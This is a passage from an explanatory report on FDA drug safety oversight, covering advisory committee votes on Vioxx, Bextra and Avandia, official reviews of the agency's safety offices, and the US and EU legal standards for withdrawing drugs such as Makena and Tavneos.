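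The ties may not have caused the votes. According to California Healthline's *Grassley Requests Information on FDA’s COX-2 Inhibitor Panel’s Financial Ties to Industry*, members of the arthritis committee voted 7–0 for Bextra and 6–1 for Vioxx, while members of the drug safety committee voted 7–2 against Bextra and split 5–5 on Vioxx. Leaving out the seven arthritis members would also have reversed both results, to 13–10 against Bextra and 14–11 against Vioxx. Arthritis specialists see patients in pain, and they are also the doctors that makers of arthritis drugs tend to hire. Either fact could explain their votes, and the published totals are not enough to separate the two explanations. Studies of health records have the same confounding problem.

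The ten members supported Merck's drug as strongly as Pfizer's, although the companies were rivals. That looks more like a shared view of these drugs than loyalty to one company. Later research on FDA drug committees found that members with ties only to the sponsor tended to vote in its favour, while members with ties to many companies showed no such bias on average.

According to NZ Herald, the FDA replied that it had screened the members under its usual ethics rules. Eight of the ten said their ties had not affected their votes, and the other two declined to comment. John Farrar, a neurologist who had received research money from Pfizer, said the agency would struggle to find good people who had never spoken to a drug company. Excluding everyone with ties could leave a panel with few people who had run trials or treated many patients with the disease. But the FDA could make members' ties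 public without losing their expertise, and Wood, the chair, said it should have done so.

A 2007 law limited the number of waivers the FDA could grant, and Congress removed the limit in 2012. Waivers have still been uncommon. From 2015 to 2024, the FDA granted them to between zero and almost 4% of participants a year, according to GAO. The agency must now publish the details of each waiver before the meeting. But in 2019 it withdrew its guidance on how it judges financial conflicts, and by March 2026 it had not replaced it. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) point out in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* that the FDA has paid less attention to members who speak for patients or consumers, even though some belong to groups that drug companies help fund.

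### Avandia in 2007, 2010 and 2013

In July 2007, two months after Nissen and Wolski's paper, the FDA asked a joint panel two questions about Avandia. Members voted 20–3 that the drug increased the risk of heart problems caused by poor blood supply, and 22–1 that it should stay on sale. If the same 23 people voted both times, at least 19 of them held both views. A single vote on whether to withdraw the drug would not have shown that most members thought it increased this risk. The FDA added the boxed warning that November.

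By July 2010 researchers had published RECORD, a second analysis by Nissen's group and Graham's Medicare study. This time the FDA gave 33 members a list of options:

| Option | Votes |
|---|---|
| Keep Avandia on sale with weaker warnings | 0 |
| Keep it on sale with the same label | 3 |
| Keep it on sale with stronger warnings | 7 |
| Keep it on sale with stronger warnings and restrictions | 10 |
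| Withdraw it | 12 |
| Abstained | 1 |

No option won a majority. Withdrawal had the most votes, but 20 of the 33 members wanted Avandia to stay on sale, while 22 wanted either restrictions or withdrawal. Supporters and opponents of withdrawal could therefore both claim that the panel was on their side.

One way to interpret such a result is to order the votes from mildest to strictest and find the middle one, which here is for restrictions. If everyone who chose a milder option would have preferred restrictions to withdrawal, restrictions would have won a vote between the two by 20 to 12. They would also have beaten stronger warnings alone, by 22 to 10. The FDA chose restrictions in September, which was a reasonable reading of the votes even though only ten members had made restrictions their first choice.

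In June 2013, after the Duke researchers had re-examined RECORD, the FDA asked 26 panel members what to do about the restrictions on Avandia (its REMS). According to CardioExchange's *FDA Advisory Panel Backs Looser Restrictions on Avandia* (2013), 7 voted to remove the REMS, 13 to modify it, 5 to keep it unchanged and 1, the consumer representative, to withdraw the drug. Most reports stressed that 20 members wanted looser rules, while Nissen stressed that a majority had voted to keep access restricted. Both were accurate, since only seven had voted to remove the REMS.

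Despite the change since 2010, the panel did not conclude that Avandia was safe. Members repeatedly said that RECORD was too flawed to settle the matter, and the leader of the Duke team agreed under questioning that the trial was not strong evidence of safety. According to Pink Sheet's *Avandia Review Endorsement Aided By Good Data, Cultural Shift On Safety*, the data on deaths persuaded members to favour relaxing the programme, which had cut US use of the drug by more than 99%.

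The two panels also had different members and heard different speakers. Nissen had been a prominent critic at the 2010 meeting. In 2013 the FDA offered him only a place in the session for the public, and he did not attend. The difference between the 2010 and 2013 votes is therefore a poor measure of how much the evidence had changed.

The panel had not agreed on how to loosen the limits. When the FDA lifted them that November, its leaders kept a training requirement, although staff reviewers had favoured ending the programme when polled.

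### How often the FDA follows its committees

Daval and colleagues compared 298 votes between 2010 and 2021 with what the FDA had done by November 2022:

| Subject of the vote | FDA action matched the vote |
|---|---|
| Approving a new drug | 182 of 207 (88%) |
| Approving a new use | 51 of 57 (89%) |
| Safety action on a drug already on sale | 23 of 26 (88%) |
| Withdrawing a drug or use approved early on preliminary evidence | 6 of 8 (75%) |

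The FDA and its committees would sometimes agree even if the FDA ignored the votes, because both usually favour approval. One year after the votes on new drugs, the FDA's decisions matched 86% of the votes. If it had approved the same share of drugs without regard to the votes, about 55% would have matched.

The figure for safety votes is based on only 26 votes, so it is much less certain than the one for approvals. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 98%. Most of these votes were about labels, and only seven in 12 years were about whether to withdraw a drug for safety reasons. In all three disagreements, the committee wanted a safety measure that the FDA declined to take. One was a vote to end over-the-counter sales of a type of asthma inhaler. The FDA was stricter than its advisers after two votes on early approvals. It asked for the withdrawal of two uses of a cancer drug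 that the committee had wanted to keep.

High agreement does not prove that the votes influenced the FDA's decisions. Daval and colleagues suggest that members may predict what the agency will do, or that the agency may arrange a meeting to favour the answer it wants. Choosing the temporary members could be one way to do that. Chaudhry and colleagues found that when most temporary members disagreed with the FDA's later action, they had favoured the drug in 9 of 11 cases. When most permanent members disagreed with it, they had favoured the drug in 10 of 17.

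### What a meeting costs and what it buys

The FDA held the 2005 meeting four and a half months after Merck withdrew Vioxx, and the 2007 meeting about ten weeks after Nissen and Wolski's paper. It acted on Bextra seven weeks after the 2005 meeting and restricted Avandia ten weeks after the 2010 meeting. Among new drugs approved after a favourable vote, Daval and colleagues found a median of 74 days between the vote and approval. Staff would have spent part of this time reviewing the evidence anyway, so a committee probably adds two to four months to an urgent safety decision.

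That is a small part of the lags for Vioxx and Avandia, which lasted years. The Vioxx label did not change until 14 months after the 2001 meeting, but Berman blames the delay on Merck's resistance to the wording. The company eventually got a label that placed the heart risk below the stomach benefit. If a harm is severe, the FDA can also warn doctors first and consult a committee afterwards, as it did with Avandia in 2007.

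An advisory committee meeting brings out information, such as the three heart attacks missing from the VIGOR paper. A clear vote also makes a decision easier to defend. The FDA cited its advisers' support when it moved to withdraw Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. The agency's reputation suffered when it approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm after a nearly unanimous vote against it. A split vote, like the one on Avandia in 2010, protects the agency much less, because critics of any decision can cite the members who disagreed with it.

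### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The number of drug committee meetings had already fallen before 2025, from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021, by Daval and colleagues' count. In 2025 the FDA made decisions on only seven committee recommendations and went against three of them, according to figures from the investment bank Jefferies in BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. Two of the three were approvals after negative votes. Seven decisions are too few to show that the agency has become less willing to follow committees' advice.

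In April 2025 the FDA announced that it would remove industry representatives from its advisory committees where the law allowed. These members had no vote on the drug committees. That September the head of the FDA's drug centre, George Tidmarsh, said that the agency wanted to stop asking panels to vote on individual drugs. KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs* quotes him as saying "I don't think they're needed" and calling the meetings a huge amount of work for companies and the FDA. Some companies still wanted the meetings. National Center for Health Research's *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings* reports that at least three companies said the FDA had told them to prepare for a meeting and then changed its mind.

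Martin Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, instead convened hand-picked "expert panels" on subjects such as antidepressants in pregnancy. FDA officials told GAO that the law on advisory committees does not cover these panels. Craven (2026) reports in *Experts argue recent FDA expert panels may violate FACA requirements* that two Harvard researchers, Daval and Aaron Kesselheim, argue the panels may break that law. The panels are quicker to set up, but they would be of little use in a dispute like the one over Avandia if the agency could fill them with people who already agreed with it.

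Votes on individual products continued in the summer of 2026, after an acting commissioner had replaced Makary. In June a committee unanimously backed Moderna's flu vaccine, which the FDA had earlier declined to review (Alvarado, 2026, *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel*). In July another committee supported Replimune's melanoma treatment, which the agency had rejected twice, although doubts remained among the agency's scientists (Gardner, 2026, *Replimune melanoma drug wins support of FDA panel*).

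A third committee narrowly recommended wider use of four peptides, which are small protein-like molecules. Fidler (2026) notes in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* that there was little substantial evidence that the peptides were safe or effective. Before the meeting, FDA staff had raised concerns about conflicts of interest, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*.

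## Inside the FDA: official inquiries into its drug safety work

When Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, two offices in the FDA's drug centre handled the safety of drugs already on sale. The new drugs office, which had approved the drugs, also decided whether to change a label, limit sales or seek a withdrawal. The safety office analysed side effects and gave advice, which the new drugs office could ignore.

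David Graham, the safety office epidemiologist behind the Kaiser study of Vioxx, criticized this arrangement before the Senate Finance Committee seven weeks after the withdrawal. In *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*, Graham (2004) called it "an inherent conflict of interest". He said that reviewers who had declared a drug safe and effective tended to deny that anything was wrong with it, and that nothing could happen until the safety office had convinced them.

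### Graham's testimony and his managers' reply

In August 2004 Graham was preparing to tell a conference in France that doctors should not prescribe high-dose Vioxx. By his account, the head of the new drugs office suggested in an email that he change this conclusion, because the FDA was "not contemplating" a warning against the high dose. Managers in his own office threatened to stop him presenting the study. On 22 September, eight days before Merck withdrew the drug, one of them called the study "a scientific rumor" at a meeting with the new drugs office.

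Graham was a party to the dispute he described, and his supervisors had thought his results too preliminary. But his record made him hard to dismiss as an alarmist. He had recommended withdrawing 12 drugs over his career, and only two of them were still on sale.

His managers did not reject all of his criticism. Pharmaceutical Processing World's *‘Independent’ Drug Safety Office Seen As Goal of Senate Vioxx Investigation* (2004) quotes Sandra Kweder of the new drugs office as calling an independent safety office "an idea worth looking carefully at". HealthDay reported that she and the acting commissioner, Lester Crawford, also pointed to a five-step plan to strengthen drug safety. California Healthline's *FDA Researcher Who Raised Concerns About Vioxx, Other Medications Feared Losing Job* says the Washington Post found that some other managers had anonymously telephoned a whistleblower protection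 group to discredit him.

Graham also objected that the new drugs office treated a drug as safe until someone showed with 95% certainty that it was not. He compared this to leaving an umbrella at home when the chance of rain is 80%. The comparison is loose, because a statistically significant result does not mean that the drug is 95% likely to be harmful. But he was right that a strict threshold leaves more harmful drugs on sale while researchers gather data.

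### What GAO found in 2006

GAO spent more than a year examining how the two offices worked together, and its *Drug Safety* (2006) confirmed Graham's description of the structure. It reported that in the 2005 financial year the new drugs office had 715 staff and spent $110.6 million, while the safety office had 106 staff and spent $26.9 million. More than half of the new drugs office's money came from company fees. Companies had paid these fees since 1992, and in return the FDA accepted deadlines for reviewing their applications. Safety work on drugs already on sale had no such deadlines.

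The new drugs office also chose most of the questions the safety office studied. The safety office's main monitoring unit completed about 600 analyses in the 2004 financial year, of which the new drugs office had requested 71% and the unit had started only 7% itself. Several safety staff complained that their reports fell into a "black hole". Their managers could not tell GAO what safety actions the staff had recommended in 2004, because nobody kept track. The safety office and its predecessors had eight directors in ten years.

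Some disagreements never reached the FDA's outside advisers. In February 2004 the agency stopped a safety office epidemiologist from presenting his finding that antidepressants were linked to suicidal thoughts and behaviour in children. The new drugs office thought the companies had classified the cases inconsistently and wanted outside experts to check them. The epidemiologist proposed that, during the check, the FDA discourage the use of all but one of the drugs in depressed children. The FDA asked for stronger cautions in March and, after the check was finished, boxed warnings in October. The heads of the drug centre and the new drugs office later told GAO that keeping him from presenting had been a mistake.

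The case of Arava, an arthritis drug, is less clear. Safety staff recommended withdrawing it in 2002 because of liver damage. In 2003, the new drugs office kept their analysis out of an advisory committee meeting, arguing that some of the cases were not acute liver failure and that Arava had not caused others. Senior managers in both offices agreed, and the drug stayed on sale with stronger warnings. The safety staff may have been wrong, but the committee could have judged that for itself if it had seen their analysis.

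GAO did not assess the science in these disputes, and it warned against generalising from its four main case studies. Staff told GAO that the two offices agreed most of the time. Disputes did not always set one office against the other. In 1997 some staff from both offices wanted to propose withdrawing Propulsid, a heartburn drug that could disturb the heart's rhythm, but the FDA chose further label changes. A 1998 warning, which the sponsor sent to 800,000 health professionals, did not significantly reduce the share of users who should never have been prescribed the drug. The sponsor withdrew Propulsid in 2000.

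GAO's account of the FDA's standard of evidence differs from Graham's. Graham described a fixed threshold that was too high, whereas GAO found that officials judged each case individually, with no established criteria for deciding which action to take or when. Both accounts could be partly true, since reviewers without a written rule may fall back on the statistical test they use for approvals.

The FDA might not have acted quickly on Vioxx even with a more powerful safety office. In 2001 that office's staff reviewed spontaneous reports of heart trouble in Vioxx users and concluded that the reports could not establish that the drug was the cause. The staff needed better data, but the FDA was spending less than $1 million a year on its main research agreements with outside groups. One long safety trial would have cost an estimated $3 million to $7 million.

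GAO recommended a system for tracking safety issues, a clearer process for major decisions, a more independent way to settle disputes and a defined role for the safety office at advisory committee meetings. It also suggested that Congress consider giving the FDA more power to require studies.

### The Institute of Medicine's recommendations

The FDA had meanwhile asked the Institute of Medicine, part of the National Academies, to review the whole drug safety system. Graham told the senators to expect nothing "meaningful or effective" from the review, because a panel in the late 1970s had recommended a separate safety operation and the FDA had never created one.

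The Institute of Medicine released its review in September 2006 and published it as *The Future of Drug Safety* (2007). The report blamed too little money, weak legal powers, a poor organisational culture and a failure to tell the public about risks promptly. Its chapter on culture, *A Culture of Safety* (2007), drew on confidential conversations with more than 30 current FDA staff. Managers told the committee that the safety office lacked the skills for a larger role and that its quarrel with the new drugs office was just a squabble.

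The committee thought part of the trouble came from training. Staff in the new drugs office mostly worked with randomised trials and had less confidence in studies of health records. Safety staff were comfortable with records but knew less about trials. They also saw little of the evidence on a drug's benefits, which may be why some colleagues found them too cautious. The committee therefore wanted every team reviewing a new drug to include someone from the safety office, and the two offices to share authority over safety actions after approval.

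It also worried that the fee deadlines put pressure on reviewers. In a 2003 government survey, 18% of 401 reviewers said they had felt pressure to approve a drug despite reservations. But there was little evidence that faster reviews had led to more withdrawals. One study of 20 withdrawals found no link between withdrawal and the speed of approval. The withdrawal rate rose from 1.6% in 1993–1996 to 5.3% in 1997–2000, but it had been 4.4% in 1985–1988, before the fees began. These rates are based on only 15 withdrawals in total.

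The FDA answered in January 2007 with a document also titled *The Future of Drug Safety*. The agency said it substantially agreed with the committee, but Citeline's *FDA's Selective Response to the IoM Drug Safety Report* noted that several of the FDA's measures differed somewhat from what the committee had intended. The table shows what became of some of the main recommendations.

| Recommendation | Outcome |
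|---|---|
| Power to order studies, label changes and limits on distribution | Adopted by Congress in 2007 |
| Compulsory registration of trials and posting of results | Adopted by Congress in 2007 |
| Advisory committee on communicating with patients | Adopted by the FDA without waiting for a law |
| Joint authority for the two offices | Changed: pilot projects in 2007, then an agreement in 2008 that left formal authority mostly with the new drugs office |
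| Safety office member on every review team | Changed: a pilot project to test the idea |
| Outside board to advise on management | Changed: the FDA hired consultants |
| Publication of the FDA's assessments of all studies done after approval | Changed: case-by-case decisions and a newsletter with summaries |
| Online publication of all review files, including those on later changes to a drug's licence | Refused for the later changes |
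| Six-year term for the FDA commissioner | Not adopted by Congress |

The FDA refused to post all the later review files because people rarely asked for them and staff time was scarce. It had a stronger reason for not publishing every safety assessment, since publicising a false signal might lead patients to stop taking a drug that was helping them. However, keeping an assessment private prevents outsiders from noticing when officials have overlooked a real danger. Publishing the assessment together with any staff disagreement would reduce both problems.

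### New powers and a new agreement

Before 2007, the FDA could require a study after approval only in a few situations. Otherwise it had to negotiate with companies, and GAO cited an estimate that they completed only 24% of such studies between 1991 and 2003. The FDA also lacked explicit authority to order a label change. Yet it said in its January 2007 reply that it already had the legal authority it needed.

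In September 2007, Congress expanded the FDA's powers through the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act. The law let the agency order studies and trials of drugs already on sale, require changes to safety information on labels, and impose a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS). It also authorised more money for drug safety, from taxes and company fees, as the FDA noted in a later report to Congress.

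These powers might have shortened the dispute over the Vioxx label, because Merck would have found it harder to hold out over the wording. They might also have led to a heart trial, but only if the FDA had wanted one, so the relationship between the two offices still mattered.

In June 2008 the heads of the two offices signed FDA's *Memorandum of Agreement*, which Janet Woodcock, the director of the drug centre, approved. It covered any safety issue that might lead to a withdrawal, a restriction, a new study or a significant warning. Teams from both offices would handle these issues and give both views equal weight. If the office heads could not agree, they would promptly take the dispute to the director, with a written record of both positions.

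The safety office took the lead on studies of health records and on preventing medication errors, but the new drugs office kept the formal authority for most decisions, including withdrawals. Under the agreement, the safety office would sign some decisions itself once it had the staff and expertise. The agreement did not legally bind the FDA, and it would lapse after a year unless renewed.

Citeline's *Separate But Equal* described the agreement as mostly putting existing practice in writing. The offices had already argued intensely in 2007 over Zelnorm, a bowel drug linked to heart problems. Still, the written rules gave safety staff something to cite if colleagues ignored them.

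The agreement also committed both offices to tracking significant safety issues until they were resolved. By then the FDA was introducing a single electronic system to replace the separate records that its offices and divisions kept. Outsiders can now follow some of this work. The 2022 study of potential signals from the FDA's report database could show how many the agency had resolved and what it had done about them. In 2006 the safety office could not have provided the same information even about its own recommendations.

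### Avandia as a test of the agreement

The two offices had already disagreed about Avandia in public, at the July 2007 advisory committee meeting. Pink Sheet's *CDER Offices Go Public With "Fundamental Disagreement" Over Avandia* (CDER is the FDA's drug centre) called the meeting embarrassing for the agency. In 2010 the offices again made opposing recommendations, with the safety office favouring stricter action. Woodcock kept the drug on sale but restricted it heavily. Pink Sheet's *Anatomy Of The Avandia Decision* (2010) said her decision "split the difference" between the two offices.

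This was roughly how the 2008 agreement was supposed to work. The staff put their disagreement in writing, and someone senior to both offices settled it. Under the old arrangement, the new drugs office could have followed its own view. The availability of pioglitazone made this compromise easier to defend, though a compromise between two positions is not necessarily correct.

The agreement was less successful at producing a quick decision. More than three years passed between the public disagreement and the restrictions. The FDA spent part of that time waiting for RECORD and other evidence, but the agreement set no deadline for the offices to decide with the evidence they had. Woodcock was also not fully independent, because she was responsible for approvals as well as safety. GAO had made the same criticism of the Drug Safety Oversight Board, an internal body created in 2005 partly to settle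 disputes between the offices. The board reported to the centre's director and had not handled any formal disputes by early 2006.

An agreement between two offices also does little to help a reviewer who disagrees with managers in his own office. Thomas Marciniak, who criticized RECORD, worked in the new drugs office. Before the 2013 meeting on Avandia, three of the office's managers wrote a memo responding to his reviews, which they called "unsolicited". RPM Report's *Memo To File* reproduces the memo. The FDA included it in the committee's briefing papers, so members at least knew about the dispute, unlike the advisers on Arava and antidepressants, who met without hearing from the safety staff.

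### Should a separate agency handle safety?

Senator Charles Grassley, who chaired the 2004 hearing, and several consumer groups wanted to take safety decisions away from the people who approved drugs. Some proposed an independent centre within the FDA, and others proposed a separate agency. Reviewers who recommend withdrawing a drug they had approved may seem to be admitting a mistake, a problem independent staff would not have. Independent staff could also have their own budget and choose their own investigations.

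The Institute of Medicine preferred to keep drug review and safety monitoring together. A decision to withdraw a drug depends on its benefits as well as its harms, and the people who reviewed the original trials often know most about both, so excluding them could lose that knowledge. Safety officials working alone might also become too cautious, since the public would blame them for deaths from a drug they had left on sale but would rarely notice patients who suffered because a useful drug had been withdrawn. But the committee accepted that if its milder reforms failed, Congress might have to impose major structural changes.

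An independent safety office would not necessarily act faster. In France, the pharmacovigilance committee itself kept asking for more studies of Mediator. At the FDA, managers in the safety office were among those who resisted Graham's conclusions. The FDA could also act quickly under its existing structure when the two sides agreed, as it did over Bextra in 2005.

The evidence supports independent investigation more than it supports a separate agency with the power to withdraw drugs. Safety staff could have the money to start their own studies, the right to publish the results and the power to demand a decision by a fixed date. Officials who also know the drug's benefits could still make that decision, but they would have to explain publicly any disagreement with the safety staff.

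### Later audits and recent changes

In November 2009 GAO reported that the FDA had begun to improve its monitoring of drugs on sale but needed to do more. The safety office still had not been given much of the responsibility it was promised. Pink Sheet's *FDA Drug Safety Reforms Not Enough To Fix Problems, IoM Committee Says* reports that the FDA blamed a lack of money, but GAO thought the agency needed a deadline. Nine years later, the FDA's staff manual still said that the safety office's monitoring unit was to review reports with the new drugs office and work with other offices to "recommend appropriate actions" (FDA, 2018).

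Two problems the Institute of Medicine described were still current in 2026. It had found the FDA's database of side effects "outdated and inefficient", and the agency replaced the system again in March. Its committee had also counted eight commissioners and seven acting commissioners in 30 years, and argued that temporary leaders tend to put off difficult decisions. By the summer of 2026, the FDA again had an acting commissioner.

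## What the law requires to approve a drug and to remove one

US law has different rules for approving a drug and for removing one on who must prove what, and how firmly. David Graham complained in 2004 that the FDA's new drugs office treated a drug as safe until someone proved otherwise, but the law gives the FDA more room to act on doubt than that suggests. Much of the delay comes from procedure.

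### The two standards in US law

Section 355 of Title 21 of the U.S. Code sets the standards for approving a drug and for removing one. A company that wants to sell a new drug must submit tests showing that it is safe and "substantial evidence" that it works. Substantial evidence means adequate and well-controlled studies from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug has its claimed effect. One such study can be enough if other evidence supports it. The FDA must refuse a drug if the tests show that it is unsafe, if they fail to show that it is safe, or if there is too little information to tell.

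To withdraw an approval, the FDA must notify the company, offer it a hearing and make at least one of several findings. These are the main ones:

- Experience or scientific data show that the drug is unsafe.
- New evidence, considered together with the old, shows that the drug is "not shown to be safe".
- New information reveals a lack of substantial evidence that the drug works.
- The company's application contained an untrue statement of a material fact.

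Because of the phrase "not shown to be safe", the FDA does not always have to prove that a drug causes harm. In Hess & Clark v. FDA (1974), a federal appeals court interpreted nearly identical wording in the law on animal drugs. It held that the FDA must first produce new evidence that calls the drug's safety into question, and that the manufacturer must then prove the drug is safe.

| Decision | Who must show what | Status of the drug meanwhile |
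|---|---|---|
| Approval | The company must show that the drug is safe and works | Off the market |
| Withdrawal because the drug is unsafe | The FDA must show that it is unsafe | On sale |
| Withdrawal because safety is in doubt | The FDA must produce new evidence, then the company must show that the drug is safe | On sale |
| Withdrawal because effectiveness is in doubt | The FDA must produce new information, then the company must show substantial evidence that the drug works | On sale |
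| Emergency suspension | The health secretary must find an "imminent hazard" to public health | Off the market |

The law allows evidence that a drug is unsafe to come from "clinical or other experience" as well as from tests. Merck argued on scientific grounds that only randomised trials could settle the question of Vioxx, but the law did not require such trials for a withdrawal. The FDA could have relied on health records if it found them convincing.

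### Why the same doubt has opposite effects

Suppose trials of a diabetes drug give a relative risk of 1.3 for heart attacks and strokes, with a confidence interval of 0.85 to 2.0. Under the guidance the FDA issued in 2008 after the Avandia dispute, a company could not get this drug approved, because the upper end of the interval is above 1.8. If the drug were already on sale, its maker would point out that the interval includes 1, so nobody had shown that the drug did harm.

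The FDA could reply that nobody had shown the drug to be safe either. But it would have to begin a formal proceeding, and the company could keep selling the drug until the proceeding ended. Being able to keep selling matters more than the difference in wording between the two standards. A company whose new drug the FDA proposes to refuse can also ask for a hearing, under the same rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), but it earns nothing from the drug while it waits, so it wants a quick decision.

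The statute also sets deadlines for a hearing on a refusal to approve a drug, but not for a hearing on an ordinary withdrawal. A refusal hearing must normally start within 120 days of the FDA's notice, and the decision must follow within 90 days of the final written arguments.

An emergency suspension avoids the wait, because the hearing comes afterwards. But the health secretary must make the decision and cannot delegate it to the FDA. The best-known use was in 1977, against phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of acid in the blood. An increase in heart attacks that experts had disputed for years would be hard to describe as an imminent hazard.

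The courts add less delay than one might expect. A company has 60 days to appeal against a withdrawal, but the withdrawal takes effect in the meantime unless the court orders otherwise. The court must also accept the FDA's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them.

### Makena: four years from a failed trial to an order

Makena, a hormone injection meant to prevent premature birth, was in one respect an easier case than Avandia, because the FDA had approved it early, in February 2011, on condition that the company confirm the benefit in another trial. The first trial had enrolled 463 women who had already had a premature baby. About 37% of those on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% on placebo. The second trial was supposed to show whether the babies were healthier.

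That trial enrolled about 1,700 women and reported in March 2019. Births before 35 weeks occurred in about 11% of both groups, and the babies in the treated group were no healthier than the others. In October 2019 an advisory committee voted 9 to 7 to recommend withdrawal. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal a year later, and the company asked for a hearing.

Covis, which by then owned Makena, argued that the two trials had studied different people. Most women in the second trial lived in Russia or Ukraine and had a lower risk of premature birth than those in the first, so the drug might still help American women at high risk. Covis wanted to keep selling it to them while running another trial. The FDA's reviewers replied that they could not find convincing evidence of a benefit in any group of women. Keeping the drug on sale would also have made a new trial harder to run. The second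 trial had recruited mostly abroad partly because American doctors already used Makena routinely, and few of their patients wanted to risk getting a placebo.

The hearing took three days in October 2022, and the advisers voted 14–1 against keeping Makena on sale. The FDA's commissioner and chief scientist ordered its withdrawal on 6 April 2023, two and a half years after the proposal and about four years after the trial results. During that time, women continued to receive a drug with side effects and no proven benefit. Yet a failed confirmatory trial is a sufficient reason to withdraw a drug approved early, so the FDA did not have to show that Makena was harmful or useless. Federal regulations reproduced on the website CustomsMobile list the same reason for biological products.

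In December 2022, two months after the hearing, Congress replaced this procedure for drugs approved early and eliminated the formal hearing. The company now gets an explanation of the proposed withdrawal, a meeting with the commissioner or a deputy, and a chance to appeal in writing. The FDA must invite public comments. It must also consult an advisory committee if the company asks, unless one has already advised it on the withdrawal. Congress also let the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it approves such a drug.

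The FDA first used the new procedure on Pepaxto, a cancer drug. It proposed withdrawal in July 2023 and made its final decision about seven months later, in February 2024. Comparing this case with Makena somewhat overstates how much faster the new procedure is, because Pepaxto's maker had already stopped selling the drug in the United States and had little to gain from delay. Vioxx and Avandia had ordinary approvals, so a dispute over a drug approved that way would still go through the older process.

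### Precaution and new evidence in European law

The EU's 2001 medicines directive similarly sets different standards for approving a medicine and removing one. Regulators refuse a licence if the applicant has "insufficiently substantiated" that the medicine works, or if its benefits do not outweigh its risks. They suspend or revoke a licence if they conclude that the medicine is harmful, does not work or has risks that outweigh its benefits. Before a 2004 amendment, the directive required them to act when a medicine "proves to be harmful". It now requires them to act when they take the view that the medicine is harmful.

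The leading case on how much doubt justifies withdrawal concerned appetite suppressants. In March 2000 the European Commission ordered EU countries to withdraw several amphetamine-like slimming drugs. It relied on new medical guidelines that required obesity drugs to work over the long term. Artegodan, a German company that sold one of the drugs, sued along with other manufacturers. In November 2002 the EU's General Court, then called the Court of First Instance, annulled the withdrawals.

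The court held that, under the precautionary principle, public health comes before economic interests, and an authority can withdraw a drug without resolving the scientific uncertainty. But the authority must provide new, "solid and convincing evidence" that raises reasonable doubts about the drug's safety or effectiveness. The Commission had applied a stricter test to drugs whose effectiveness was no more doubtful than before. The court held that even a consensus among doctors in favour of the stricter test was not enough without new data to support it.

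Requiring new evidence protects companies from losing a licence because a committee has changed its mind. It also protects drugs that regulators approved under weak standards and would refuse today. A drug that no one has studied since its approval is especially hard to withdraw under this rule, which gives companies a reason not to study their drugs after approval.

The Commission appealed. In July 2003 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, upheld the result, but only because the Commission had lacked the power to order these particular withdrawals. It did not rule on the General Court's reasoning about precaution or the need for new evidence, and the General Court has cited that reasoning in later cases. Artegodan sued for damages and finally lost in 2012.

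Mediator stayed on sale in France for seven years after the 2002 judgment. The 1999 reports were new evidence, strengthened by the drug's similarity to the suspended fenfluramines, so European law probably would have allowed France to withdraw Mediator earlier. The French inspectors blamed officials for giving the drug the benefit of the doubt.

### Tavneos: a dispute that began in 2025

Tavneos (avacopan) treats a rare disease in which the immune system inflames small blood vessels. The FDA approved it in October 2021 based on one trial with 331 patients. According to the FDA's *Proposal to Withdraw Marketing Approval; Notice of Opportunity for a Hearing* (2026), the first analysis of that trial, in November 2019, did not show that significantly more patients stayed in remission on Tavneos. Staff at the developer, ChemoCentryx, then chose nine patients for reassessment, knowing which treatment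 each had received. The reassessment changed five patients on Tavneos from "not in sustained remission" to "sustained remission", which made the result statistically significant. ChemoCentryx gave the FDA only the second analysis.

The FDA learned of this in 2025 from an expert's report in a shareholders' lawsuit. Amgen, which had bought ChemoCentryx in 2022, confirmed the main facts but maintained that the reassessments were appropriate. In January 2026 the FDA asked Amgen to withdraw the drug voluntarily, and the company declined, according to *FDA weighs pulling Amgen drug* in Becker's Hospital Review. The FDA formally proposed withdrawal in April.

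The legal grounds were the lack of evidence that Tavneos works and the untrue statements in the application. The FDA had also identified 76 cases of liver injury in people taking the drug, including eight deaths, but it rated the drug as the probable cause in only four and a possible cause in the rest. Those reports would have been a weak basis for finding the drug unsafe, whereas Amgen has to supply the missing proof that it works.

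*Amgen Seeks FDA Hearing, Files New Data to Prevent Tavneos Market Withdrawal* (Farhat, 2026) reports that Amgen responded in July with more than 70 studies of patients in ordinary care, covering over 2,200 people. Many such studies may not meet the legal definition of substantial evidence, which requires well-controlled investigations. Amgen may not get a hearing either, because the commissioner can rule without one unless the company presents specific facts that show a genuine dispute.

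The FDA's letter gave the company 60 days after publication of the proposal to file its evidence. The final deadline was 29 July, about 90 days after publication, judging by the dates in *Amgen makes its case for hearing to keep Tavneos* (Moran, 2026). The FDA was still deciding at the end of August, according to *UK advocates prepare for potential withdrawal of AAV therapy* (Wexler). The agency still lacks a permanent commissioner. *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) reports that some analysts expect this to last for the rest of President Trump's term.

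Europe acted faster. The EMA learned of the problem in January 2026, according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *EU Finalizes Tavneos Withdrawal as European Commission Confirms Data Integrity Findings* (2026), and its committee recommended revoking the licence in June. The Commission revoked it in early August, according to Kansteiner's *Tavneos trial flagged for 'serious breaches' of protocol* (2026). EMA's *Tavneos* gives as the reason that the benefits were "no longer proven" to outweigh the risks, which is close to the test for a new drug. The law only partly explains the speed. Fierce Pharma's *Europe's CHMP reverses endorsement of Tavneos as Amgen FDA hearing looms* reports that the companies that sold Tavneos in Europe said they would respect the outcome, so the regulators faced less resistance than the FDA did.

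### Who should bear the burden?

One reason to demand more before removing a drug is that patients already depend on it. Amgen (2026) argues that people with the disease Tavneos treats have very few options and that the drug reduces their need for steroids, which have serious side effects. Even if a drug's average benefit is unproven, a patient who is doing well on it may reasonably fear changing treatment.

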